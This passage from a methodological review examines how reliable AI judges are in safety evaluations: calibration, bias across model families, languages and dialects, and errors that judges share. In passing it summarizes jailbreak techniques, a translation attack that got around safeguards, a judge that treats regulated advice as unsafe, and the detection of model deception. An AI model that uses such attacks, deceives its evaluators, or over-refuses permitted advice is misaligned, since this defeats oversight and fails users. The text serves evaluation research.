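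Whether Gemini flags too little or the others flag too much depends on the human reference, which was one psychologist. On about 109 messages, Gemini scored boundary safety 0.49 points higher than he did, while GPT-5.4 mini scored it 0.64 lower and Claude 0.53 lower, so his scores were roughly in the middle. He had helped design the rubric and described himself as tolerant of continued warmth toward a user in acute crisis.

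The evidence against Gemini is stronger for crisis handling, where its scores averaged 1.89 points higher than his, though only about 11 of the messages he scored are available for comparison. In one conversation, a user was holding blades, and the AI responded warmly but didn't mention emergency help or involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling.

### A panel that depends on one family

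Family preference can matter even when several companies' models judge together. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5% respectively. The benchmark counted a response as unacceptable if its weighted average was at least 1.7.

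With these weights, Claude nearly decides the result alone. If it gives a 2, the response fails even if both other judges give a 1. If it gives a 1, the response passes unless GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or GPT-5.4 gives a 3 and Gemini a 5. Slight leniency toward its own family when choosing between a 1 and a 2 would therefore directly lower that family's failure rate.

Claude models had the lowest failure rates, with 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 7.0% for Opus 4.6, compared with 21.7% for GPT-5.5 and 58.0% for GPT-5.4. If the Claude judge was slightly lenient toward its own family, that probably wouldn't explain the gap between 2.3% and 58.0%, but it could affect smaller gaps. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to maximise agreement with human annotators, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. This agreement supports the panel's overall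 accuracy but doesn't show that its errors are equal across model families.

### Moderation across languages

A judge can also be less accurate in one language than another, which a severity term doesn't describe. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. The cases included hateful text without slurs or insults, and harmless text that resembled hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

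The table gives results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen hateful case as worse than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score .50. The last column gives the native speakers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless cases.

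| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Ranking accuracy | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | .84 | .99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | .81 | .93 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | .59 | .86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | .54 | .92 |

The model flagged about as many harmless cases in Arabic as in English but missed seven times as many hateful ones, so it is much worse at telling hateful from harmless cases in Arabic. If it had only applied a higher threshold for flagging Arabic cases, it would have missed more hateful ones but also flagged fewer harmless ones. Someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the model treats Hindi most fairly.

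Greater capability widened the gap between languages. Average ranking accuracy rose from .65 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to .81 for the 8-billion one in nine of the eleven languages, but barely changed in Arabic and Hindi. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than native speakers.

Sabadin and colleagues also highlight PolyGuard, another moderation model, which wrongly flagged 69% of harmless cases in Arabic, its highest rate for any language, and missed more hateful cases there than in any language except Hindi. The evidence on false alarms is weak, because by the researchers' own test PolyGuard's rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce. Ten languages with the same true error rate of 10% would show an average gap of 9 percentage points between best and worst if each had 100 cases. The models were built to check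 requests to AI systems rather than social media posts. The researchers also work for or advise a company that sells moderation technology, though they tested none of its products.

This study measures the judge because the texts were fixed, whereas studies of how often models comply with harmful requests in different languages measure the target model. Sabadin and colleagues cite one such study, in which translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

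Both problems can occur together in an audit in another language, and each can mask the other. Suppose a target gives harmful replies 10% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Arabic. Ignoring false alarms, a judge with Qwen3Guard's miss rates would flag 9.1% of all replies in English and 11.0% in Arabic. The audit would show almost no difference between the languages, even though the target gives harmful replies three times as often in Arabic.

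Evidence on general-purpose judges is less direct. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which an AI judge agreed with people less when it scored answers directly (a kappa of .31) than when it compared pairs (.49). Agreement on direct scores was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Low agreement could come from noise, severity or poor human labels, so it can show where to investigate but not which way the judge errs.

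Agreement between judges also depends on the criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports fairly stable agreement on whether a model refused a violent request, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity, where judgments varied with the judge and the language.

### Dialects

Matched pairs give cleaner evidence about dialects because both texts have the same meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares scores for paired texts in standard American English and African American English. The scores come from reward models, which rate another model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce better ones. If a reward model responded only to meaning, the average difference within pairs would be zero. Most showed a difference, but every reward model preferred standard English on some tasks and African American English on others.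 An average over all tasks could therefore hide both biases, and a single correction for dialect would make the bias worse on some tasks.

The bias must have come from how the words combined rather than from individual dialect words, because words and word fragments found only in the dialect versions scored higher than those found only in the standard ones.

The quality of the pairs limits such studies. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) points out that most benchmarks create the dialect text by translating standard English, which tends to understate the effects of real dialect. Translation can also alter the meaning, and a judge that responds to that change isn't biased. The study's consistency measure is meant to separate such changes in meaning from the model's own bias. The study also tests which dialect the models favor when writing, which concerns the model as a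 target rather than as a judge.

Giving an AI judge more information about the writer may not reduce its bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the traits of people based on their tweets. The models were biased against users of African American English whether they read one tweet or a pair, and naming the dialect made the bias stronger. Sap and colleagues found the opposite in people, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its dialect. The tasks differ, but an instruction that makes human raters fairer may not do the same for an AI judge.

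### English learners

Differences in average scores between groups of language learners are weak evidence of bias, because the groups can differ in proficiency. Researchers therefore compare the AI's scores with human scores within each group. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 880 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers more leniently than human raters did, which shows general leniency. It was most lenient toward the German speakers, and only this extra leniency suggests differential rater functioning.

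The composition of the training data can affect whether an AI scorer shows group bias. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to score middle-school science answers. They compared the gap between English learners and other students in the AI's scores with the same gap in human scores. They found no bias when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, but possible problems with about 200. Human scores were used both to train the models and to test them for bias, so if the human scorers had marked English learners down for their English rather than their science, a model that copied them would have shown no bias on this test.

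A judge that works from a prompt needs no such training data, but it may still recognise a writer's background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had a model score essays and guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. When the guess was right, scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones, and when it was wrong, they were smaller. Recognising a non-native writer may change how the model scores, but the essays that reveal one most clearly probably also contain the most unusual English, which may make them harder to score. Adding the writer's first language to the prompt for some essays and leaving it out for others would help separate the two explanations, because the essays would stay the same.

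## What correction removes and what it leaves

An evaluator who finds a rater effect may still be unable to correct it. Detecting an effect, adjusting existing scores for it, and changing the procedure to prevent it are separate tasks, and few effects allow all three.

| Effect | Detecting it | Adjusting existing scores | Changing the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | Residual correlations suggest it; edited responses can show it | No method that keeps the real links between criteria | A separate call for each criterion |
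| Centrality | Spread of scores, thresholds for each judge | Stretch the scale to match trusted scores | Scored examples in the prompt, with mixed success |
| Drift | Rescoring a fixed set of responses | Convert the new version's scores to the old scale | Keep one version for as long as the provider offers it |
| Differential rater functioning | Group terms, matched pairs | A separate offset for each group, from trusted scores | For model families, judges from outside the families compared |

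No adjustment can recover a distinction that the judge never made. If a central judge gives a 7 to transcripts that deserve an 8 and to those that deserve a 9, they will still have equal scores after the scale is stretched. Adding a fixed offset to the scores of Arabic posts doesn't help if the judge can hardly tell hateful ones from harmless ones. To correct for halo, an analyst could subtract each response's average across the criteria, but that would also remove information about how bad the response is overall.

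### Calibration on human-scored anchors

To calibrate a judge, an evaluator has it score an anchor set, a fixed set of responses with trusted scores, and finds a rule that converts its scores to the human scale. Three rules are common:

- A mean offset adds the difference between the human average and the judge's average to every score. It removes constant severity.
- Linear equating also matches the spread. A judge's score *J* becomes mean_H + (SD_H / SD_J)(J − mean_J), where H stands for the human scores.
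- Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If 90% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 90% of the human scores are 8 or lower, a 7 becomes an 8. The rule can follow a curve, but it needs more anchors because it estimates each part of the scale separately.

The invented central judge described earlier gave a 7.95 to a transcript that deserved a 9. A mean offset would not change that score, because the judge's average was already correct. Its standard deviation was 0.7 times the true one, so linear equating divides the score's distance from the average, 2.45, by 0.7. The distance becomes 3.5, which brings the score back to 9.

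Sunkavalli tested all three rules on his Portuguese essays, in an analysis he added after registration. He calibrated each judge on 100 randomly chosen essays, measured its root-mean-square error on 400 others, and repeated this 200 times. This measure gives large mistakes extra weight. The last two columns show results, as shares of all essays, for Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, at a pass mark of 600.

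| Calibration | Error, average of 12 judges | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

An offset cut Nova Lite's wrong decisions from 57% of essays to 26%, mostly by replacing many wrongful fails with a smaller number of wrongful passes. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unaided, even after calibration. By a trained rater's standard, uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of one set of English essays, with a median of 66%, while a second trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

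More anchors would barely have helped. The error with an offset was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These figures fit the formula 159 × √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of anchors and the 1/n term comes from imprecision in the offset. The 159 points are the judges' disagreement with the human scores about individual essays, which would remain even with unlimited anchors. Some of that disagreement is error in the human scores.

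Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile equating to overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. If a rule gives a judge's scores the same mean and spread as the human scores, and the two correlate at *r*, the error is

SD_H × √(2(1 − r))

The straight line that best predicts the human scores has a smaller error:

SD_H × √(1 − r²)

The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them was about .515. With these values, the formulas give an expected error of 177 points for equating and 154 for regression. These nearly match the errors reported for equipercentile and linear equating, respectively. The reported "linear equating" was therefore probably a regression, which pulls scores toward the average when a judge is unreliable.

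With a correlation of .5, regression moves a transcript that the judge scored two standard deviations above average to only one above. This minimises the average error, but it brings back centrality and could drop a serious transcript below the threshold for human review. Equating keeps roughly the right number of transcripts above the threshold, but they are not always the transcripts that should be there.

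### When a calibration stops being valid

Calibrating each model version separately can remove the effect of a version change on averages. When Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays, the spurious 133-point fall between them shrank to an average of 0.1 points. Any single calibration could still be wrong by about 13 points in either direction.

A calibration from one task may not work on another. From the Portuguese essays to the English ones, the judges' severity relative to human raters changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The essay collections have no demographic data, so Sunkavalli couldn't check whether one calibration works for all groups of students.

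A calibration made for one model may not work for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one calibration between two models can make the corrected comparison rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. Suppose Model A deceives in 20% of its replies and Model B in 30%. A judge catches 80% of A's deceptive replies but only 40% of B's, which are subtler, and it wrongly flags 10% of honest replies from both. The judge therefore flags 24% of A's replies and 19% of B's.

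The usual correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Applying A's rates to both models gives corrected figures of (24 − 10)/0.7 = 20% for A and (19 − 10)/0.7 = 13% for B. Model B still looks more honest, and the correction widens the gap from 5 points to 7.

### Correcting the human labels

Calibration passes on any errors in the human scores, so it can help to correct those scores first. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this with ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models but also human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Agreement between raters who scored the same summaries, measured by weighted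 kappa, ranged from .31 to .50 across the criteria.

T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected the scores with a many-facet Rasch model that had separate thresholds for each rater, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. They explain that severe raters, including one who avoided the ends of the scale, had scored the larger of these two models.

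The new ranking is uncertain, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present their work as a proof of concept. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a rater's constant severity should have affected every source about equally. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one. Each model's scale has its own zero, so some of the reordering may come from how the scales line up.

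A developer who calibrates a judge to a few people's raw scores will copy those people's severity into the judge. Fitting a rater model to the human scores first can reduce this, provided the raters scored some of the same responses.

### The error that all judges share

The main limit on correction comes from errors that judges have in common. Leaving severity aside, suppose judge *j* gives response *i* the score

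X_ij = t_i + c_i + e_ij

where *t* is the true quality, *c* is an error that every judge makes on this response, and *e* is the judge's own error. For example, *c* would be positive on confident answers if all the judges overrated confidence. The three terms are independent.

The covariance between any two judges' scores is σ²_t + σ²_c, where *t* is quality and *c* is the error the judges share. Moving some of *c* into *t* leaves every score the same, so the scores alone can't separate the two. A Rasch model or a variance table that uses only the judges' scores therefore counts the shared error as quality.

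Averaging *n* judges gives an error variance of σ²_c + σ²_e/n, where σ²_c is the variance of the error the judges share and σ²_e is the variance of each judge's own error. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The table uses a true-quality variance of 1, σ²_c = 0.3 and σ²_e = 0.5. Apparent reliability is the share of variance that the judges have in common, and actual reliability is the share that comes from true quality.

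| Judges | Error variance | Apparent reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | .72 | .56 |
| 3 | 0.47 | .89 | .68 |
| 12 | 0.34 | .97 | .75 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 1.00 | .77 |

The gains from extra judges that generalizability theory projects are gains in apparent reliability.

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that prefer wordy answers. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* are

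θ_a − θ_b + w(x_a − x_b)

where θ is quality, *x* is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, and *w* is the judge's preference for wordiness. (They also include a term for the order of the answers, which the data can estimate.) If we add 1 to the quality of every wordy answer and subtract 1 from *w*, every probability stays the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about *w*, and sets with 26 times as many comparisons contained none either. Any correction for wordiness therefore depends on an assumption, usually that wordiness and quality are unrelated. Where longer summaries really were better, the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones.

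Xu and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to write the same content in a terse and a wordy version, so that quality is the same and the judge's choice shows which style it prefers. This works only for biases the researcher has thought of. The other is to apply a correction only if it doesn't reduce agreement with a few trusted comparisons. With at least 10 comparisons, no correction passed this check on tasks where wordiness was a real sign of quality. On tasks where wordiness was misleading, corrections passed 34% of the time with 10 comparisons and 59% with 40.

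### How often judges make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch measured shared errors in their study comparing whole-rubric scoring with separate calls. They included Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. From each of seven human-rated datasets, they took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had answered the same items. Despite Jev's different design, 242 of the three models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched its wrong answer.

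Some errors would be repeated by chance, especially if all the judges tend to score low. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore calculated how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other responses with the same criterion and human label. If the judges' errors were independent, the repetition rate would have been 50.3%. For a second decision model, the observed rate was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors. Letting the judges vote did not clearly improve on the most accurate judge.

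Some of these errors may be due to the human labels. Where several people had rated the material, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria, in which case every AI judge would have missed them in the same way. A developer could fix such shared errors by adding the conventions to the rubric.

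Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the invented example above, ρ is 0.3/0.8, or .375, so no panel could be worth more than 2.7 judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to 300 pairs of replies from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Judges had to pick the reply in each pair that people preferred.

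| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | .29 | 2.3 | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | .32 | 1.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | .60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| All eleven | 67% | .25 | 3.1 | 71% |

The three leading models from different companies had the most similar errors, and their majority vote was no more accurate than their average member. Adding weaker models made the panel more diverse and raised the vote's accuracy to 71%, which only matched that average. Yang and colleagues also found that using models from different families with the same prompt wasn't enough to make their errors independent.

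Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, with a ceiling of 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they used the correct answers.

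AI judges may also assess behaviour in the same way as the models they score. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, then had 151 people and three AI judges rate samples of the models' writing. No AI judge rated models from its own company. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. Length, formatting and enthusiastic punctuation didn't explain the correlation with the AI judges' ratings.

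One explanation is that training gives models a common idea of a good assistant, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The evidence is thin, because the difference appeared on one of five traits, with a p-value of .04 before any correction for multiple tests. Contreras calls it suggestive. People and judges also agreed fairly well on this trait (.59). The possibility is a reason not to validate a judge against models' self-reports.

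### What remains after a Rasch model

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examined the disagreement that remains after fitting a Rasch model. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each group, then averaged the size of the residuals for each summary on each criterion. They call this average "residual hardness", and it is higher when the group's scores are further from the Rasch model's predictions.

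The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at .37, but their residual hardness at only .145. With only the three expert raters and the seven larger models included, the rank correlation rose to .69 for quality but was .09 for hardness. Noise explains part of the low hardness correlations, because each hardness figure averages the residuals of only a few raters.

On consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), 75% of the summaries were hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% for people. Correcting for severity would still leave a good deal of scatter in the judges' consistency scores, and people could help most there. But it is difficult to identify the hard summaries in advance. A classifier that used features such as length and the number of digits did only modestly better than guessing.

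A mistake that all the judges make leaves small residuals, so low residual hardness doesn't mean the judges are right. An evaluator who sends only the cases with large residuals to human reviewers would miss these shared errors.

### How far human anchors solve the problem

Human scores can reveal an error that AI judges share, as long as people don't make it too. In the example above, the covariance between two judges' scores is 1.3. If human scores contain only true quality and independent noise, the covariance between a judge's scores and a human's is 1.0, and the difference of 0.3 is the variance of the shared error.

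If people make the same error at half the strength, the covariance between judge and human rises to 1.15 and the estimated shared error falls to 0.15. If they make it at full strength, the estimate is zero, and calibrating the judges to the human scores does not remove the error.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows that two imperfect sets of anchor scores can sometimes replace a clean one. With *K* for the covariance between judges, *M₁* and *M₂* for the judges' covariances with each anchor set, and *P* for the covariance between the anchor sets, the variance of true quality is

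σ²_t = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

If the two anchor sets contain the shared error at half and one-fifth strength, the values are 1.3, 1.15, 1.06 and 1.03, and the formula correctly gives 1. The formula fails if either set contains the error at full strength, because the denominator is then zero.

The method isn't ready for safety scores. It assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality, but this was false for both real panels Sunkavalli tested, one of people and one of AI judges. It also needs scores on a continuous scale. If judges and people only choose among ordered categories, the same data can fit a correlation of either .30 or .80 between the anchors' errors and the judges' shared error, and adding more anchor sets of the same kind doesn't help.

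The number of anchors an evaluator needs depends on the use. For individual scores, 10 to 30 are nearly as good as 100, because the judge's other errors are much larger than the error in the offset. That is too few for a target's average, because an error in the offset shifts every score the same way and doesn't average out. With 30 anchors, the offset in the essay audit would have a standard error of about 29 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar point about right-or-wrong verdicts. A judge can label a huge test set cheaply, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled set. A larger panel of judges also uses more of the available labels, according to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), because the evaluator needs labels both to learn how to combine the judges and to check the result.

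Dorner and colleagues proved a stricter limit in 2025, which Kohli summarises. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, estimating a 5% failure rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 labels without a judge, and would still take at least 230 with such a judge.

Some safety questions are also hard for people. The TASTE benchmark's estimate for humans, for example, implies that even experienced researchers sometimes disagree about which of two safety research proposals is better. Adding more people reduces the effect of individual errors but not of shared ones, just as with AI judges. For some criteria, a developer can avoid relying on human judgement by constructing the anchors. If they insert a false statement about a test result into a transcript, the statement is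 false whatever the raters think, although people still have to decide whether that deception deserves a 5 or an 8.

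## What error remains in safety evaluations

Most outputs in a safety evaluation are harmless, so a judge has more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a failure. Suppose a target fails 4% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 4% of the good outputs. In 1,000 outputs, it flags 36 of the 40 failures and about 38 of the 960 good outputs, so just over half of its flags are wrong. If the target fails only once in 1,000 outputs, about 98% of the same judge's flags are wrong.

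Developers often reduce an AI judge's verdicts to the share of outputs that score above a threshold, then compare the shares for two models. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the comparison usually still ranks them correctly. But models differ in how they write, so a judge may wrongly flag one model's harmless outputs more often than another's.

### Two equally safe targets

In an invented example, two targets each fail 4% of the time. The judge catches 90% of each target's failures, but it wrongly flags 2% of Target A's good outputs and 6% of Target B's.

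| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Observed failure rate | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| Corrected with the average false-alarm rate | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Corrected with each target's own rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The observed rate for Target A is 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 2%, or 5.5%. A developer who has measured only the judge's average false-alarm rate, 4%, subtracts it from both observed rates and divides by 0.90 − 0.04. This widens the gap between the two equally safe targets from 3.8 points to 4.5, and B now appears to fail more than three times as often as A. Any correction that uses the same rates for both targets has this effect, because subtracting the same number from both leaves the gap unchanged and dividing by a number below 1 increases it.

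In Fiedler's work on shared calibrations, the judge could also miss more of one model's failures than another's. This matters less when failures are rare. At a 4% failure rate, a four-point difference in detection rates changes the observed gap between the models by only 0.16 points, while the same difference in false-alarm rates changes it by 3.84 points.

Measuring a separate false-alarm rate for each target takes many human labels. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point requires about 750 good outputs, and a rate of 6% requires about 2,200. Running a longer evaluation doesn't remove the need for these labels. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, scored by a separate judge model. If the sessions were independent, chance would shift a 4% failure rate by only about 0.8 points either way, much less than the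 false gap in the example.

### An audit of four harm judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges' accuracy varies from one target model to another. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, to four open-weight models. They tried five ways to get past the models' safeguards, ranging from repeated plain requests to automated searches for wording that works. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges designed to detect harmful content.

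On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges did little better than guessing. When the models received plain requests, HarmBench's own judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the attack method and the category of harm, and no single attack was hardest to judge for every target model.

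A different threshold would not have solved the problem. For Llama's outputs, the judge JailJudge had a ranking accuracy between .48 and .64, depending on the attack, compared with .50 for guessing.

However, the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because most of the remaining outputs were refusals or irrelevant text. People rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong.

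Because of this selection, human raters did not see any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit provides little evidence about missed harm. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) provides some, reporting that changes such as restyling a model's output could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

The near-chance accuracy also applies only to the selected outputs. If 90% of all outputs are plain refusals that a judge always recognises, and the judge classifies 55% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. That would look excellent in an ordinary validation study, but the flagged outputs determine the reported success rate of an attack, so high overall accuracy would not make that rate trustworthy.

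Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. One attack in the audit tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, and evaluators normally count an attack as successful if the judge flags any output. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless outputs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 10,000 attempts, if its errors are independent.

The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that were correct. In one comparison, this moved the method that relied on mass sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed failures, so the corrected rates may be too low. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

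They also propose using only the 41 requests that judges assessed most accurately, for which average accuracy was 70%. Some of that improvement is automatic, since they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy on them. A benchmark restricted to easily judged requests may also leave out subtler harms.

The human labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers manually checked 90 outputs that hired labellers had marked as harmful or harmless, and agreed with 95% of the labels. But the labellers counted an output as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that used a different definition would score lower on accuracy even if it read the output correctly.

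### What six judges meant by "safe"

A May 2026 study, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, shows how much judges can differ over what counts as safe. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response written by GPT-4o mini, such as whether it was safe and whether it included warnings. Of the English responses, 300 concerned either advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or automated decisions, such as hiring; 56 concerned violence and other overt harms.

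The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with the percentage of matching verdicts in brackets.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −.04 (74%) | .60 (92%) |
| Refusal | .40 (99.8%) | .90 (95%) |
| Helpfulness | .19 (90%) | .78 (90%) |
| Warnings | .13 (82%) | .52 (81%) |
| Explanation | .54 (77%) | .52 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | .19 (85%) | .03 (54%) |

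Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. Two judges that each flag a random 3% of responses will agree 94% of the time. On helpfulness, the judges agreed about 90% of the time in both categories, but alpha was .19 in one and .78 in the other.

Much of the disagreement behind the near-zero alpha for safety could come from one severe judge applying a clear rule of its own, rather than from inconsistent judging. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice at all. If Haiku had called three-quarters of the responses unsafe and the other five judges had called them all safe, average pairwise agreement would have been 75%, close to the 74% observed, and alpha would have been slightly negative. A more precise rubric could reduce this kind of disagreement.

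GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict to all the regulated advice in every language. This could reflect general leniency or a preference for its own writing. The study had only one target model, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also translated the responses into five languages. For violence and other overt harms, agreement between judges on safety was .60 in English, .48 in Hindi and .42 in Telugu. Some of the decline may come from the machine translation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English version of a response safe but the Hindi version unsafe because it lacked warnings, which the English version also lacked.

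Rewording the English advice also changed verdicts. Gemini's safety verdicts on different versions of the same response matched 78% of the time. Some of the changes in verdict may have been right, because the rewrites included stronger and weaker endorsements, and a more confident endorsement of bad advice may be less safe. The study had no human labels, so it can measure disagreement but can't show which judge was right.

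### Transcripts edited to contain a violation

An evaluator can get more certain labels by editing transcripts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that does this. One model plans a series of edits, another carries them out, and a person can accept, change or reject the result. The tool can edit an agent's transcript so that it violates or satisfies the rubric. It can also change only the layout, wording or length of a response, which shouldn't affect its score.

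Dev and colleagues tested four judges on transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, using 16 transcripts of each kind.

| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Opus and Gemini were equally accurate overall but made different errors. If a target's true failure rate were 4%, a judge with Gemini's error rates would report a failure rate of 27.5%, and one with GPT-4o's would report 9.5%. The best panel of three judges had the same error rates as GPT-4o alone.

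These results are too imprecise to rank the judges. Opus's miss rate of 31% has a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 59%. Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and attribute the small samples to cost. A human reviewer also had to modify 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations.

The results for layout changes are harder to interpret because the four judges did worse on them than on paraphrases in one benchmark and better in another. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict on 50% to 62% of responses with a changed layout and 72% of paraphrases. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of national security risks, the figures were 73% to 83% for layout changes and 58% for paraphrases.

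The test counts agreement with the expected verdict, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer before and after an edit also fails. When the judges scored unedited HarmBench responses repeatedly, 68% of their verdicts matched the expected verdict. The failures after a layout change therefore include errors that the judges would have made anyway.

### Petri 2.0's panel

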